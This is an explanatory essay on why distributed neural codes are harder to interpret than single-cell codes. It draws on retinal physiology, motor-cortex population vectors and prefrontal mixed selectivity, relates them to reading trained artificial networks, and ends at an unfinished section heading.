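# Why distributed neural codes are harder to interpret than single-cell codes, and how neuroscience helps in reading trained networks

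## What is a neural code, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A neural code is the correspondence between patterns of activity in a network of neurons and what those patterns represent, such as an object in view or a quantity like the pitch of a tone. The same idea applies to artificial neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain and underlie today's image recognition and language models. Interpreting a code means working out this correspondence by recording the network's activity or interfering with it.

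How hard it is to interpret a neural code depends a good deal on whether an observer can study the neurons one at a time. That approach worked well in the retina. In much of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and in most trained artificial networks, the information lies in patterns across many neurons or in the connections between them, so an observer can learn little from recording a single neuron.

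### The parts of a network

A *unit* is one element of a network. In a brain, a unit is a neuron, a cell that sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Physiologists usually measure its activity as a firing rate, the number of spikes in a given time, though the exact timing of spikes can also carry information. In an artificial network, a unit is one coordinate of a layer, and its activity is a number. An *activity pattern* is the list of all the units' activities at one moment. With N units, the pattern is a list of N numbers, so we can treat it as a vector, a point in N-dimensional space.

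Units affect one another through connections, and the strength of a connection is its *weight*. A standard artificial unit computes

activity = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the activities of the units that feed into it, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. In brains the synapses, the junctions between neurons, play the part of the weights, although real neurons combine their inputs less tidily.

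Activity changes from moment to moment with the input, while weights change mainly through learning. The weights therefore hold what a network has learned, even when every unit is silent. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) write in *Distributed Representations* that an inactive memory pattern does not exist anywhere in the network, and that the weights only make it possible to recreate it.

Neuroscientists often describe a single unit by its *tuning curve* or its *receptive field*. The tuning curve is the unit's average response as a function of one variable. To measure one, an experimenter might show a bar at many angles, several times each, and plot the mean firing rate against the angle. The receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that changes the unit's response, such as a small patch of the visual field with a bright centre and a dark surround. Both descriptions apply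 directly to artificial networks, where the experimenter can present as many images as computing time allows.

A *readout* is an operation that extracts a variable from an activity pattern. It is often a weighted sum followed by a threshold, which is roughly what one later unit can compute. An experimenter can fit a readout to recorded activity even if nothing in the network performs the same operation.

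### Eight objects in two codes

Suppose a network has to distinguish eight objects using units that are either active (1) or silent (0). A local code gives each object its own unit, so it needs eight units. A dense code uses every combination of active and silent units, so it needs only three units, which have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Object | Local code (eight units) | Dense code (three units) |
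|---|---|---|
| cup | 10000000 | 000 |
| key | 01000000 | 001 |
| shoe | 00100000 | 010 |
| spoon | 00010000 | 011 |
| cat | 00001000 | 100 |
| fern | 00000100 | 101 |
| crab | 00000010 | 110 |
| oak | 00000001 | 111 |

Suppose an observer records from one unit and finds it active. In the local code, this is enough to identify the object. If the fourth unit is active, for example, the object is a spoon. In the dense code, an active third unit leaves four candidates (key, spoon, fern, oak), and the observer needs the other two units to tell which it is. What the third unit distinguishes also depends on the first. It separates plants from animals when the first unit is active, and metal things from the rest when the first is silent. An experimenter who tested the third unit only with living things would wrongly conclude that it detects plants.

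If all eight objects are equally likely, each dense unit carries one bit of information on average and each local unit only about 0.54, because a local unit is silent most of the time and its silence excludes just one object. The dense units are hard to read, even though they carry more information, because each one splits the objects into two halves, and neither half necessarily matches a category the observer has a word for.

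The dense code is less of an obstacle for later units in the network, at least for some purposes. A unit that weights the three dense units by +1, −1 and +1 receives a sum of 2 for the fern and at most 1 for everything else, so with a threshold between 1 and 2 it responds only to the fern. But no weighted sum with a threshold can pick out the group of key, spoon, cat and crab. Key and cat would each have to exceed the threshold, and the cup, with all its units silent, would have to stay at or below it. The fern's pattern is the sum of the key's and the cat's, so the fern would also exceed the threshold, even though it is outside the group. In the local code, a single readout unit can pick out any group and needs only a positive weight on each member's unit. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, describe this as a general drawback of dense codes, in which the mapping from pattern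 to output is usually too complicated for one layer of weights. They add that a dense code can hold only one item at a time. For example, overlaying the patterns for key and shoe gives the pattern for spoon.

### The range from local to dense

The two codes in the table are ends of a range. Foldiak and Endres order codes by the average fraction of units active at once, which runs from close to 0 for a local code to about 1/2 for a dense one. Any code above 1/2 is equivalent to one below 1/2 with active and silent swapped. In the table, the fractions are 1/8 and exactly 1/2.

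A sparse code lies between local and dense codes. Each item activates a small set of units, and each unit belongs to many such sets. With 100 binary units, a local code can represent 100 items, while a sparse code can represent 4,950 using patterns of exactly two active units, or about 75 million using patterns of exactly five. A dense code can represent 2¹⁰⁰, roughly 10³⁰, far more than any animal could use. According to Földiák's *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, a local code can represent any number of items at the same time, a sparse code several, and a dense code only one. In the same comparison, tolerance of damage rises from none in a local code to very high in a dense one.

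Overlap between patterns also lets a network generalise. In a simple example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights leading out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If the pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, the network will tend to associate gorillas with onions too. With one unit per species, what it learned about chimpanzees would not carry over to gorillas without some extra mechanism. When the facts are unrelated, the same sharing is a problem, usually called interference.

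Sparseness is only a rough guide to how readable a code is. People use "sparse" to describe both the fraction of units active for one item and the fraction of items that activate one unit, but these are different measures. Foldiak and Endres give the extreme case of a population whose units are all copies of each other. Each unit may respond to very few items, but all the units are active whenever one is.

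Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, add another dimension, perplexity, which they define as the degree to which the things that activate a unit are unrelated to one another. A code can be very sparse and still have high perplexity. In the rodent hippocampus, a region that supports memory and navigation, few neurons are active at any moment, but a neuron may fire at one location in one enclosure and at a quite different location in another that looks almost the same. An observer who knows where a neuron fires in the first enclosure therefore cannot infer where it will fire in the second.

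### The dispute over what counts as local

Hinton and colleagues defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The popular image of a local code is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. The phrase dates from around 1969, and for decades people used it mostly as a joke.

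In a 2009 review, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that the evidence from single neurons was compatible with local codes, at least for familiar words, faces and objects. He held that a neuron need not code for everything it responds to. Bowers restates this position in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, where he says that a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and more weakly to similar ones, and that identification happens when its firing passes a threshold. Page (2017) uses a similar definition in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*. For example, a model is local for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. Several units may respond maximally to the same word, and each may respond somewhat to other words.

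Plaut and McClelland objected, among other things, that Bowers had not defined "codes for". They took him to be describing where knowledge is stored in the weights. They illustrated this with the interactive activation model, an artificial network from 1981 with one layer of units for pen strokes, one for letters and one for words. If the single unit for the word *time* is removed, the model no longer recognizes the string as a word, so the knowledge is local. But units for similar words also become partly active when the word appears, so the activity is not limited to one unit.

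They also pointed out that no finite experiment can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing. One study had found a single neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one face out of 27, but it might also have responded to faces outside the set. Their last objection concerned what counts as one thing. People recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so a local theory has to assign units to kinds of toast rather than to individual pieces. However finely it divides those kinds, some pieces that share a unit will differ in a way that matters on some occasion.

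The toast argument seems to me-

rit the short answer that Bowers gave it. A local theory claims single units only for classes that the perceiver already knows. One unit for tulips in general will do, unless the perceiver can tell one particular tulip from the rest, and the look of each flower can depend on other units active at the same time.

Measurements have not settled the matter either. Abbott, Rolls and Tovée recorded 14 face-responsive neurons in monkeys and found that the number of faces one could distinguish from the responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which they took as proof of a distributed code. Page later found the same exponential growth in a simulated network with a local code for faces. A unit that responds most strongly to one's great-aunt will also respond a little to one's grandmother, who resembles her, and hardly at all to a wrestler. Its weaker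 responses therefore carry information about faces it does not stand for.

Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, counts a unit as local if its activity has a meaning on its own, without reference to other units, even if the unit helps represent more than one thing. A letter unit is local by this definition although it takes part in many words, because its activity always means that letter. Plaut and McClelland describe the same layer more carefully, as local relative to letters and distributed relative to words. In the table above, the first dense unit is active for exactly the four living things, so it is local relative to whether an object is alive and distributed relative to which object it is.

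So a unit can stand for one thing without its activity being enough to identify that thing. A half-active great-aunt unit stands for the great-aunt by Page's definition, but an observer who sees only that unit cannot tell whether the face is hers in poor light or her sister's in good light. For anyone trying to read a network, whether the activity is enough to identify something matters more, and this can be judged only for a stated set of things to identify and a stated range of inputs.

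### Prediction, recovery and function

People use "interpretation" to mean three different things. The first is predicting a unit's response to an input, as a tuning curve does for a single variable. The second is recovering the input from the activity, which neuroscientists call decoding. The third is explaining what the activity does for the rest of the system.

The table of eight objects supplies the first two completely, since it gives every unit's response to every object and the object for every pattern. It doesn't show whether the network sorts rubbish for recycling or selects food. To learn that, we would need to know what later units do with the patterns.

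Successful decoding is therefore weak evidence about function. Plaut and McClelland note that the retina contains all the visual information a person needs to recognise an object, but a series of later areas has to transform that information before recognition is possible. Bowers endorses a similar warning about studies of face perception, where a fitted readout may succeed on units that play no important part in the function under study.

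The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how such questions relate. In his book *Vision* (1982) he distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system:

- what the system computes, and why that is the right thing to compute;
- by what procedure it does so, and how it represents the inputs and outputs;
- in what hardware the procedure runs.

Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition because addition matches how shoppers expect prices to combine. It may represent numbers in decimal or binary, with a different procedure for each, and it may run on gears or transistors.

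A neural code belongs to the middle level. A system can do the same job with a local code or a dense one, just as it can do the same sum in decimal or binary digits, so knowing one does not tell us the other. Hinton and colleagues similarly presented distributed representations as a way to implement more abstract schemes from psychology, but added that the implementation brings properties of its own, such as automatic generalisation.

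They also thought distributed codes were compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different work. The system is divided into modules, each with its own inputs and outputs. Different modules handle different kinds of content, and the distributed patterns occur inside each module. An investigator may therefore be able to tell what a module is for without being able to interpret its individual units.

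## Why could the retina be explained one cell at a time?

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells, the rods and cones, pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways between these paths. By the mid-twentieth century, physiologists were recording ganglion cells one by one and could often say what made a cell fire and what its signal might be used for.

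### Mapping a cell with a spot of light

The first recordings came from simpler eyes. In the horseshoe crab, a nerve fibre fires for as long as light falls on its receptor, and it fires faster in brighter light. The physiologist Keffer Hartline found three kinds of fibre in the frog. Some fired while a light was on, some when it went off, and some briefly when it came on and again when it went off. Each fibre responded in much the same way wherever a spot of light fell within its receptive field.

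Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, shone small spots of light through the pupil of an anaesthetised cat while a fine electrode on the retina recorded the spikes of one ganglion cell. When a spot 0.2 mm across fell near the electrode tip, one such cell fired as the light came on. When he moved the spot 0.5 mm away, the cell fired only after the light went off. At a point in between, it fired at both times. Most cells he studied had a central zone and a surrounding zone with opposite responses. Some had "on" in the centre and "off" around it, and others had the reverse. Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1984) credited Kuffler's work with most of the basic concepts of ganglion cell behaviour that physiologists were still using thirty years later.

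Kuffler's maps were accurate only under particular lighting conditions. He could turn a pure "on" response into an "on-off" response by moving the spot, enlarging it, brightening it, or dimming the background. A brighter background shrank the field, and the response from the surround disappeared first. Some fields were irregular, with isolated responsive patches away from the main zone. Still, he could usually predict the direction of a change, so one map and a few rules described much of a cell's behavior.

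### Filter, sum, threshold

The linear-nonlinear model treats a ganglion cell as the standard artificial unit described earlier. Its inputs are the light intensities at points in the receptive field. The weights are positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. The function f, often a threshold, converts the weighted sum into a firing rate. The weights usually also cover the recent past, because a cell's response depends on how the light has been changing.

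An experimenter can fit the model to a single cell without knowing anything about its neighbours. A common method is to show a randomly flickering checkerboard and average the patterns that came just before each spike. This average gives the weights, and plotting the firing rate against the weighted sum then gives f.

Suppose a row of cells responds to six points of light, three dim and three bright. Each cell weights its own point by 1 and the two neighbouring points by −0.5, and the light continues unchanged beyond both ends of the row.

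| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| "On" cell, threshold at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Off" cell, threshold at 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the third point the sum is −0.5 × 10 + 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, and at the fourth it is −0.5 × 10 + 20 − 0.5 × 20 = +5. Everywhere else the sum is zero. A firing rate cannot be negative, so the "on" cell transmits only the bright side of the edge. The dark side needs an "off" cell with the opposite weights (0.5, −1, 0.5).

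In Marr's account, the purpose of this filtering is to mark changes in intensity, which are useful because they often fall where one surface ends and another begins. The weights in the example give no response to uniform light of any brightness or to a steady ramp such as 10, 12, 14, because in both cases each point equals the average of its neighbours. Only two of the twelve cells (six "on" and six "off") are active, and they sit on either side of the edge.

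Real ganglion cells don't fit this model exactly. When Kuffler enlarged a spot until it covered the whole field, the cell he was recording still fired, so its centre and surround did not cancel. A fixed filter's output also changes with overall illumination. If the light on every point doubles, the sums at the edge double to −10 and +10, although the edge is the same. Real retinas adapt to the light level, but the basic model either leaves this out or has to be fitted separately at each level.

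### What the frog's eye detects

Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that results from small spots could be true but misleading. A spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and any of these might drive the cell. So they used a wider range of stimuli. They placed a frog in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while moving objects around the hemisphere's inner surface with a magnet behind it.

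They found four main groups of fibres:

- contrast detectors, which respond to a sharp edge, moving or still;
- convexity detectors, which respond to small dark objects with a curved or pointed boundary;
- moving-edge detectors, which respond to an edge only while it moves;
- dimming detectors, which respond when the light falls.

The convexity detectors were the most surprising. They did not respond to changes in general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark object, but they responded well when a square entered the field corner first. If a small object came in and stopped, a fibre could keep firing for a long time, until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response permanently. In one demonstration, Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object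 across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

A single weighted sum does not easily account for this, because the object contributes the same amount to the sum whether or not the grass moves with it. Researchers could still interpret the fibre on its own, but they had to describe it by the event it responded to, a small dark thing moving against its background, instead of by a map of light and dark zones.

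The purpose of such a signal was also easy to guess. A frog surrounded by motionless food will starve, but it will leap at anything the size of an insect that moves like one. The match between the signal and this behaviour is suggestive, although recordings alone cannot show that the leap depends on these fibres. Lettvin and colleagues limited their interpretation to the frog, which they had chosen partly because its retina is uniform, its eyes do not follow objects, and its eye connects to its brain in a relatively simple way.

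Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that he and Hartline, who had both worked on frog ganglion cells, at first believed little of the claims.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 Horace Barlow turned the successes with single cells into a general programme for explaining perception. He stated it as five "dogmas", which are listed on Information Philosopher's web page *Horace Barlow*. The first holds that describing what a nerve cell transmits to other cells, and how it responds to them, is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. The fourth holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as a word does. The fifth holds that a high firing rate represents high certainty that the cell's "trigger feature", the feature it responds to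 most strongly, is present.

Barlow called the dogmas speculative. The fourth and fifth take a way of reading cells that had worked in the retina and apply it to the rest of the brain. If they are right, an investigator could interpret the whole system by finding each cell's trigger feature, as Lettvin and colleagues did for the frog's optic nerve.

Marr agreed with the part of the first dogma that says perception must ultimately correspond to the cells' activity, since nothing else in the brain monitors that activity. But he thought the dogma left out what the system computes and why. In the edge example, someone could know all three weights and still not know why that particular sum would be useful to an animal. This gap was easy to overlook in the retina because people already had a fair idea of what an eye is for.

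### Why the method worked there

Five features of the retina let researchers explain what the tissue does by studying single cells. The cortex lacks most of them.

- An experimenter can set the input directly. Kuffler could place a spot 0.1 mm wide on a chosen patch of retina and watch it land there. Most cortical areas receive their input from other brain areas, and changing what an animal sees or hears controls that input only indirectly.
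- There are few steps between input and output. The shortest path from a cone to the optic nerve has two synapses. Hoshal, Holmes and colleagues, in *Stimulus-invariant aspects of the retinal code drive discriminability of natural scenes*, note that the path is largely one-way and that ganglion cells do not form direct synapses with each other. Cortical areas have many stages, with extensive connections sideways and backwards.
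- The same cell types repeat across the visual field, so what an experimenter learns from one cell applies to others of its type, with a shift in position. In the frog, each of the four groups covers the whole retina. The cortex has recurring cell types too, but cells that look alike there can respond to very different things.
- The output leaves through one known cable. Everything the brain learns from the retina arrives through the optic nerve. A cortical area sends its output to many places, often including the areas that feed it.
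- One can guess the task, at least roughly. An eye has to help its owner find food and avoid predators. This is still possible for some cortical areas, especially those close to the senses or the muscles, but much harder for areas in between.

Trained artificial networks share only some of these features. Experimenters can control the input completely, and many image networks apply the same filter at every position by design. But these networks usually have many more layers than the retina, and researchers can't guess what a middle layer does from how an animal lives.

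### Cells that do not simply add up light

Under the linear-nonlinear model, if a ganglion cell gives two cones equal weight, darkening one and brightening the other by the same amount should have no effect, because the two changes cancel in the sum. Freeman, Field and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution*, tested this on macaque midget cells, which support fine detail in vision. For 73 of 78 pairs of cones, the changes did not cancel, and the cell still fired at least half as strongly as when only one cone was darkened.

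The likely explanation is that each bipolar cell applies a threshold before the ganglion cell adds their signals. Suppose one bipolar cell turns a darkening of 1 into a signal of 1, while another turns a brightening of 1 into 0 instead of −1. The ganglion cell then receives 1 + 0 = 1, so the two changes don't cancel. If both cones feed the same bipolar cell, their signals cancel before the threshold.

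Freeman and colleagues built a model with these intermediate steps, known as subunits. On random flicker, it explained 18% more variation in firing than the linear-nonlinear model, on average across 15 retinas. The gain was 92% on the stimuli for which the two models disagreed most. So a model can predict responses to random stimuli reasonably well and still be wrong about how the cell works, because its predictions for such stimuli seldom differ much from those of a better model.

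Natural scenes contain much more of the spatial structure that matters here. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from marmosets, small monkeys, while showing a film that shifted about in the way the animals' eyes move. Instead of working out where each subunit lay, they added one number to the linear-nonlinear model:

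response = f(mean light + w × local contrast).

The mean light intensity and the local contrast are both calculated over the cell's receptive field, with more weight on points near its centre. Local contrast is the standard deviation of the light intensity there. For example, four equally weighted points might have intensities, relative to the average, of 0, 0, 0, 0 in one image and −5, +5, −5, +5 in another. The mean is 0 in both images, so the original model predicts the same response. The local contrast is 0 in the first image and 5 in the second, so the extended model can predict different responses.

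The extra term helped by different amounts depending on the cell type and the stimulus. A standard subunit model did no better, despite its detail. Midget cells were among the least sensitive to local contrast. The "on" parasol cells, which have larger receptive fields and faster responses, were much more sensitive during natural films than expected from tests with striped patterns.

These corrections make each cell harder to describe, but an experimenter can still describe it on its own. Finding the cell's function may take more work. The mouse retina has about 40 parallel output channels, and nobody yet knows which features many of them carry. In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) trained an artificial network to predict how thousands of mouse cells respond to outdoor films in green and ultraviolet light. Its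 predictions had an average correlation of 0.48 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.38 for a linear-nonlinear version.

They then searched the network for the short film clip that would most excite each cell type. In the network, one type whose function was disputed responded most to a change from green to ultraviolet, and new recordings confirmed this preference. A mouse sees this change when its gaze moves from the ground to the sky, and these cells detected it more reliably than any other type. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the signal helps the animal choose how to react to other things it sees, such as a looming object. This is a reasonable guess at the cells' task, and it required a large model and a good knowledge of the mouse's surroundings.

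### One cell type, two features

In the usual picture of the retina, all cells of one type detect the same feature, each at a different place. Deny, Ferrari and colleagues (2017), in *Multiplexed computations in retinal ganglion cells of a single type*, found an exception in the rat. They recorded many cells at once, picked out 25 fast "off" cells that responded almost identically to uniform flicker, and showed them a dark bar moving at random.

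Cells with the bar in or near their receptive field centre followed its position. The linear-nonlinear model predicted their responses well, with an average correlation of 0.79. But cells far from the bar also responded, some of them 670 μm from its nearest position, although the average field centre was 287 μm across. For these distant cells, a subunit model reached a correlation of 0.73, while the linear-nonlinear model reached 0.12, even when Deny and colleagues fitted it to these cells' responses to the distant bar.

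The distant cells responded to fast movement largely regardless of where the bar was, and they fired together. The average correlation between the responses of distant cells more than 200 μm apart was 0.53, compared with 0.02 for cells near the bar at similar separations. The two groups were the same kind of cell at different distances from the bar. When Deny and colleagues moved the bar into the centre of a previously distant cell's receptive field, the simple model worked for that cell too.

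When one bar was in the centre and another was far away, the cell responded almost as if the distant bar were absent. As the central bar became darker against the background, it gradually suppressed more of the response to the distant bar.

A spike from one of these cells may therefore signal either the position of something nearby or the sudden movement of something further off, and an observer who sees only that cell can't always tell which. Recording other cells could help, because sudden movement further off makes widely separated cells fire together, while something nearby mostly does not. This doesn't establish whether later parts of the brain use the difference. The effect also varies with cell type. In an "on" type from the same recordings, the simple model failed even when the bar was in the centre of the field.

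### Cells that fire together

Cells can also carry information jointly, even if each cell keeps responding to the same feature. If two cells fire together more often than their separate responses to the image would predict, their joint activity may contain information that is in neither cell's tuning curve.

Hoshal and colleagues measured this in the salamander. They showed a retina five natural films, each at least 80 times, and analysed the cells in groups of 20. Twenty cells that are each either active or silent in a short time window have 2²⁰ possible patterns, about a million, which is far too many to measure one by one. So they fitted a model that assigns a probability to every pattern from a much smaller set of numbers. Apart from a sign convention, it is

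P(pattern) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ).

Here σᵢ is 1 if cell i fires and 0 if it does not. The value hᵢ changes over time and represents the film's effect on that cell. The coupling Jᵢⱼ stays fixed throughout a film and represents the tendency of cells i and j to fire together more or less often than they would from the film's effect alone. Twenty cells have 190 couplings, one for each pair.

The couplings were similar across films, even though Hoshal and colleagues fitted the model to each film separately. A few were strong and most were weak. With only the strongest 19 of the 190 couplings, the model predicted the patterns almost as well as it did with all of them. The couplings probably come partly from bipolar cells that feed two ganglion cells and partly from gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

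They also tested whether the couplings would help someone reading the code. They generated artificial spikes from the fitted models and calculated how long an ideal observer would need to tell which of the five films was playing. With couplings, 20 cells were enough to identify the film within a few seconds. Without them, the observer took nearly twice as long to reach the same confidence. Couplings from a different film worked just as well as the right ones.

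This is moderate evidence that the population matters. The observer had access to the models that produced the spikes and had only five films to choose from, and an animal has neither advantage. Hoshal and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which models that treated the cells as independent kept more than 90% of the structure of the retina's responses. Describing the retina one cell at a time may therefore capture most of that structure, and how much the rest matters depends on what the brain has to extract.

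### A network with recognisable parts

The fullest model of the retina in this line of work is an artificial network. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) trained it to predict the firing of salamander ganglion cells in response to natural images, which jittered to imitate small eye movements. They gave it three layers because signals in the retina pass through at least three strong thresholds on the way to the optic nerve. The first two layers each had eight types of unit, repeated across the image, and the third contained the model ganglion cells.

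The network predicted ganglion cells' responses to images it had not seen in training almost as accurately as the cells' own variability allowed, and clearly better than linear-nonlinear models did. That limit came from only five to ten repeats of each test, so more repeats would have left more room for improvement. The network also reproduced effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli. For example, when one flash is left out of a regular series, ganglion cells fire strongly at the moment it was due, and the model cells did too. Networks trained on random flicker did not reproduce this response.

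A model can predict the retina's output well without resembling the retina inside. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked their network for this resemblance using recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas, which they had not used in training. They showed the network the same flickering checkerboard that had been shown to these cells and found which of its 16 inner types best matched each cell. On average, the match was about as close as the best match between one recorded cell and another.

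This is a demanding comparison because the training data came only from ganglion cells, and the training did not reward resemblance to the cells that feed into them. Retraining from different random starting weights also produced much the same inner units. However, most of the recorded cells were of the "off" type, so the test covered only part of the retina's variety. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also do not claim that one layer corresponds to bipolar cells and the other to amacrine cells.

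Their result depended on matching one model unit to one real cell. They contrast it with earlier comparisons between artificial networks and the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects. Those comparisons matched a network's units to weighted combinations of many neurons, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about a single neuron.

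## What changes when cortex carries information in a population?

An early measurement of how much more a population of cells can convey than a single cell came from motor cortex, which helps control voluntary movement. Cells there have simple tuning curves, but the curves are so broad that an observer needs many cells to tell where an arm is going.

### Reading the direction of a reach

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained rhesus monkeys to hold down a button in front of them and then push whichever of eight other buttons lit up. The eight targets were all 12.5 cm from the central button, in directions spread evenly through three-dimensional space. Of the 282 arm-related cells they analysed, 224 fitted the rule

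rate = b + k cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's baseline and k is the size of its modulation. Another 41 cells showed no significant preference, and 17 varied with direction in some other way.

For one cell, b and k were both about 17 spikes per second, so it fired at about 35 for its preferred direction and hardly at all for the opposite one. If an observer sees this cell firing at 26, the rule gives an angle of 60° from the preferred direction. But a cone of directions lies at that angle, and the cell fires equally for all of them.

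To combine the cells, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner gave each one an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its rate. The sum of the arrows is the *population vector*:

P = Σ (rateᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of cell i. Here is how it works for four imaginary cells on a flat surface, each with b = 20 and k = 10, when the hand moves 30° upward from the right.

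| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from b | Contribution (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| Up | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| Left | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| Down | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

The contributions add up to (17.4, 10), which points 30° above the horizontal. The "left" and "down" cells contribute as much as the others, even though they fire less than usual, because a negative change reverses a cell's arrow.

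With the 224 recorded cells, the population vector was off from the true direction by 15.8° on average, and the error for individual targets ranged from 7.2° to 21.9°. Random guessing would be off by 90° on average. A second monkey provided only 12 usable cells, and the error was 30.4°. Random sets of 12 cells from the first monkey gave an error of 29.7°, so the small sample probably explains the difference.

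*Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), a larger study of 475 cells, found an average error of 14.6°. The estimate became much less stable only when the population fell below about 150 cells. In one example, the vector pointed towards the target 160 milliseconds before the hand moved.

The same paper proves that the population vector is exact if each cell's tuning is symmetric around its preferred direction, the preferred directions are spread evenly, and b and k do not depend on preferred direction. If we add a second "up" cell to the table, the sum becomes (17.4, 15) and the estimate shifts to about 41°, even though the original cells fire as before. Accuracy also depends on the readout. Weighting the arrows by raw firing rates gave an average error of 34.1°, and subtracting each cell's average rate first reduced this to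 16.1°.

Whether the cortex itself represents direction is a separate question. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz suggested that each motor cortical cell may drive a group of muscles and that its preferred direction would then be the one in which those muscles work hardest. The cells' arrows would add up in the same way. In *Coding of movement in the motor cortex*, Georgopoulos and Carpenter (2015) describe relating these cells to the hand's path through space as a conceptual leap at a time when physiologists usually related them to joints or muscles. Later recordings found cells that correlated with both the hand's path and muscle force. In their review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) add that these correlations change over time, which is one reason many researchers now study how the whole activity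 pattern evolves during a movement.

### Cells too weak or too slow to read alone

The population vector requires a preferred direction for every cell, so investigators still have to start with single-cell tuning, which can go wrong when the tuning is weak. In the early visual cortex, influential studies from the 1980s assigned colour and form to separate patches of cells. In *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) review later recordings that found no correlation between a cell's selectivity for colour and its selectivity for orientation. If the two were segregated, the correlation should be negative. They argue that the focus on single neurons had hidden the collective effect of many weak preferences.

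Suppose a cell's average response to red differs from its response to green by only a fifth of its trial-to-trial standard deviation. An observer using that cell alone would guess the colour correctly about 54% of the time. If 100 such cells vary independently, their combined signal is ten times as strong relative to the noise, and accuracy rises to about 84%. With 400 cells it is about 98%. Real cells share some of their variability, which usually reduces the benefit. Still, an experimenter who kept only the cells with clear colour preferences could discard most of the colour information.

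Cortex also needs many cells to signal sudden events quickly. In the mouse, a cortical neuron fires no more than a few spikes per second. At 3 spikes per second, it is silent in more than 99% of 3-millisecond windows, so it can't do this alone. *Encoding performance of cortical neurons* (Revah, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose cells all receive the same extra input spike. An ideal readout needed 1,200 cells to detect that spike 90% of the time if the cells had short dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive inputs, or 700 if they had long ones. All the cells in this model carry the same message, but an observer who recorded just one would usually miss it.

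### Cells that combine variables

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, supports planning and working memory. Its cells are harder to describe than those of motor cortex because many respond to combinations of variables, a property called *mixed selectivity*. For example, a cell might respond to a picture during one task but not during another.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. In a recognition task, the monkeys judged whether a later sequence matched. In a recall task, they looked at the remembered pictures in the right order. Each sequence used two different pictures from a set of four, so there were 12 possible sequences and, across the two tasks, 24 conditions.

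Rigotti and colleagues could decode the task and the pictures from the population. They could still decode a variable after removing each cell's selectivity for it, so that no cell's average response distinguished the alternatives. Two cells are enough to show how this is possible.

| Task and picture | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, picture A | 1 | 1 |
| Recognition, picture B | 0 | 0 |
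| Recall, picture A | 0 | 1 |
| Recall, picture B | 1 | 0 |

Each cell is active for half the pictures in each task, so neither carries any information about the task by itself. Together they identify the task, because their activities match during recognition and differ during recall. Cell 2 responds to the same pictures in both tasks, while cell 1 reverses its preference when the task changes. An experimenter who averaged each cell's activity over pictures would conclude that neither cell helps to represent the task.

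Reading the task from these two cells takes more than one weighted sum. Their average pattern is (½, ½) in both tasks, so every weighted sum has the same average in both, and no threshold can separate the tasks. A readout could first identify the combination of task and picture and then report the task, or the network could add another cell.

### The exclusive-or example

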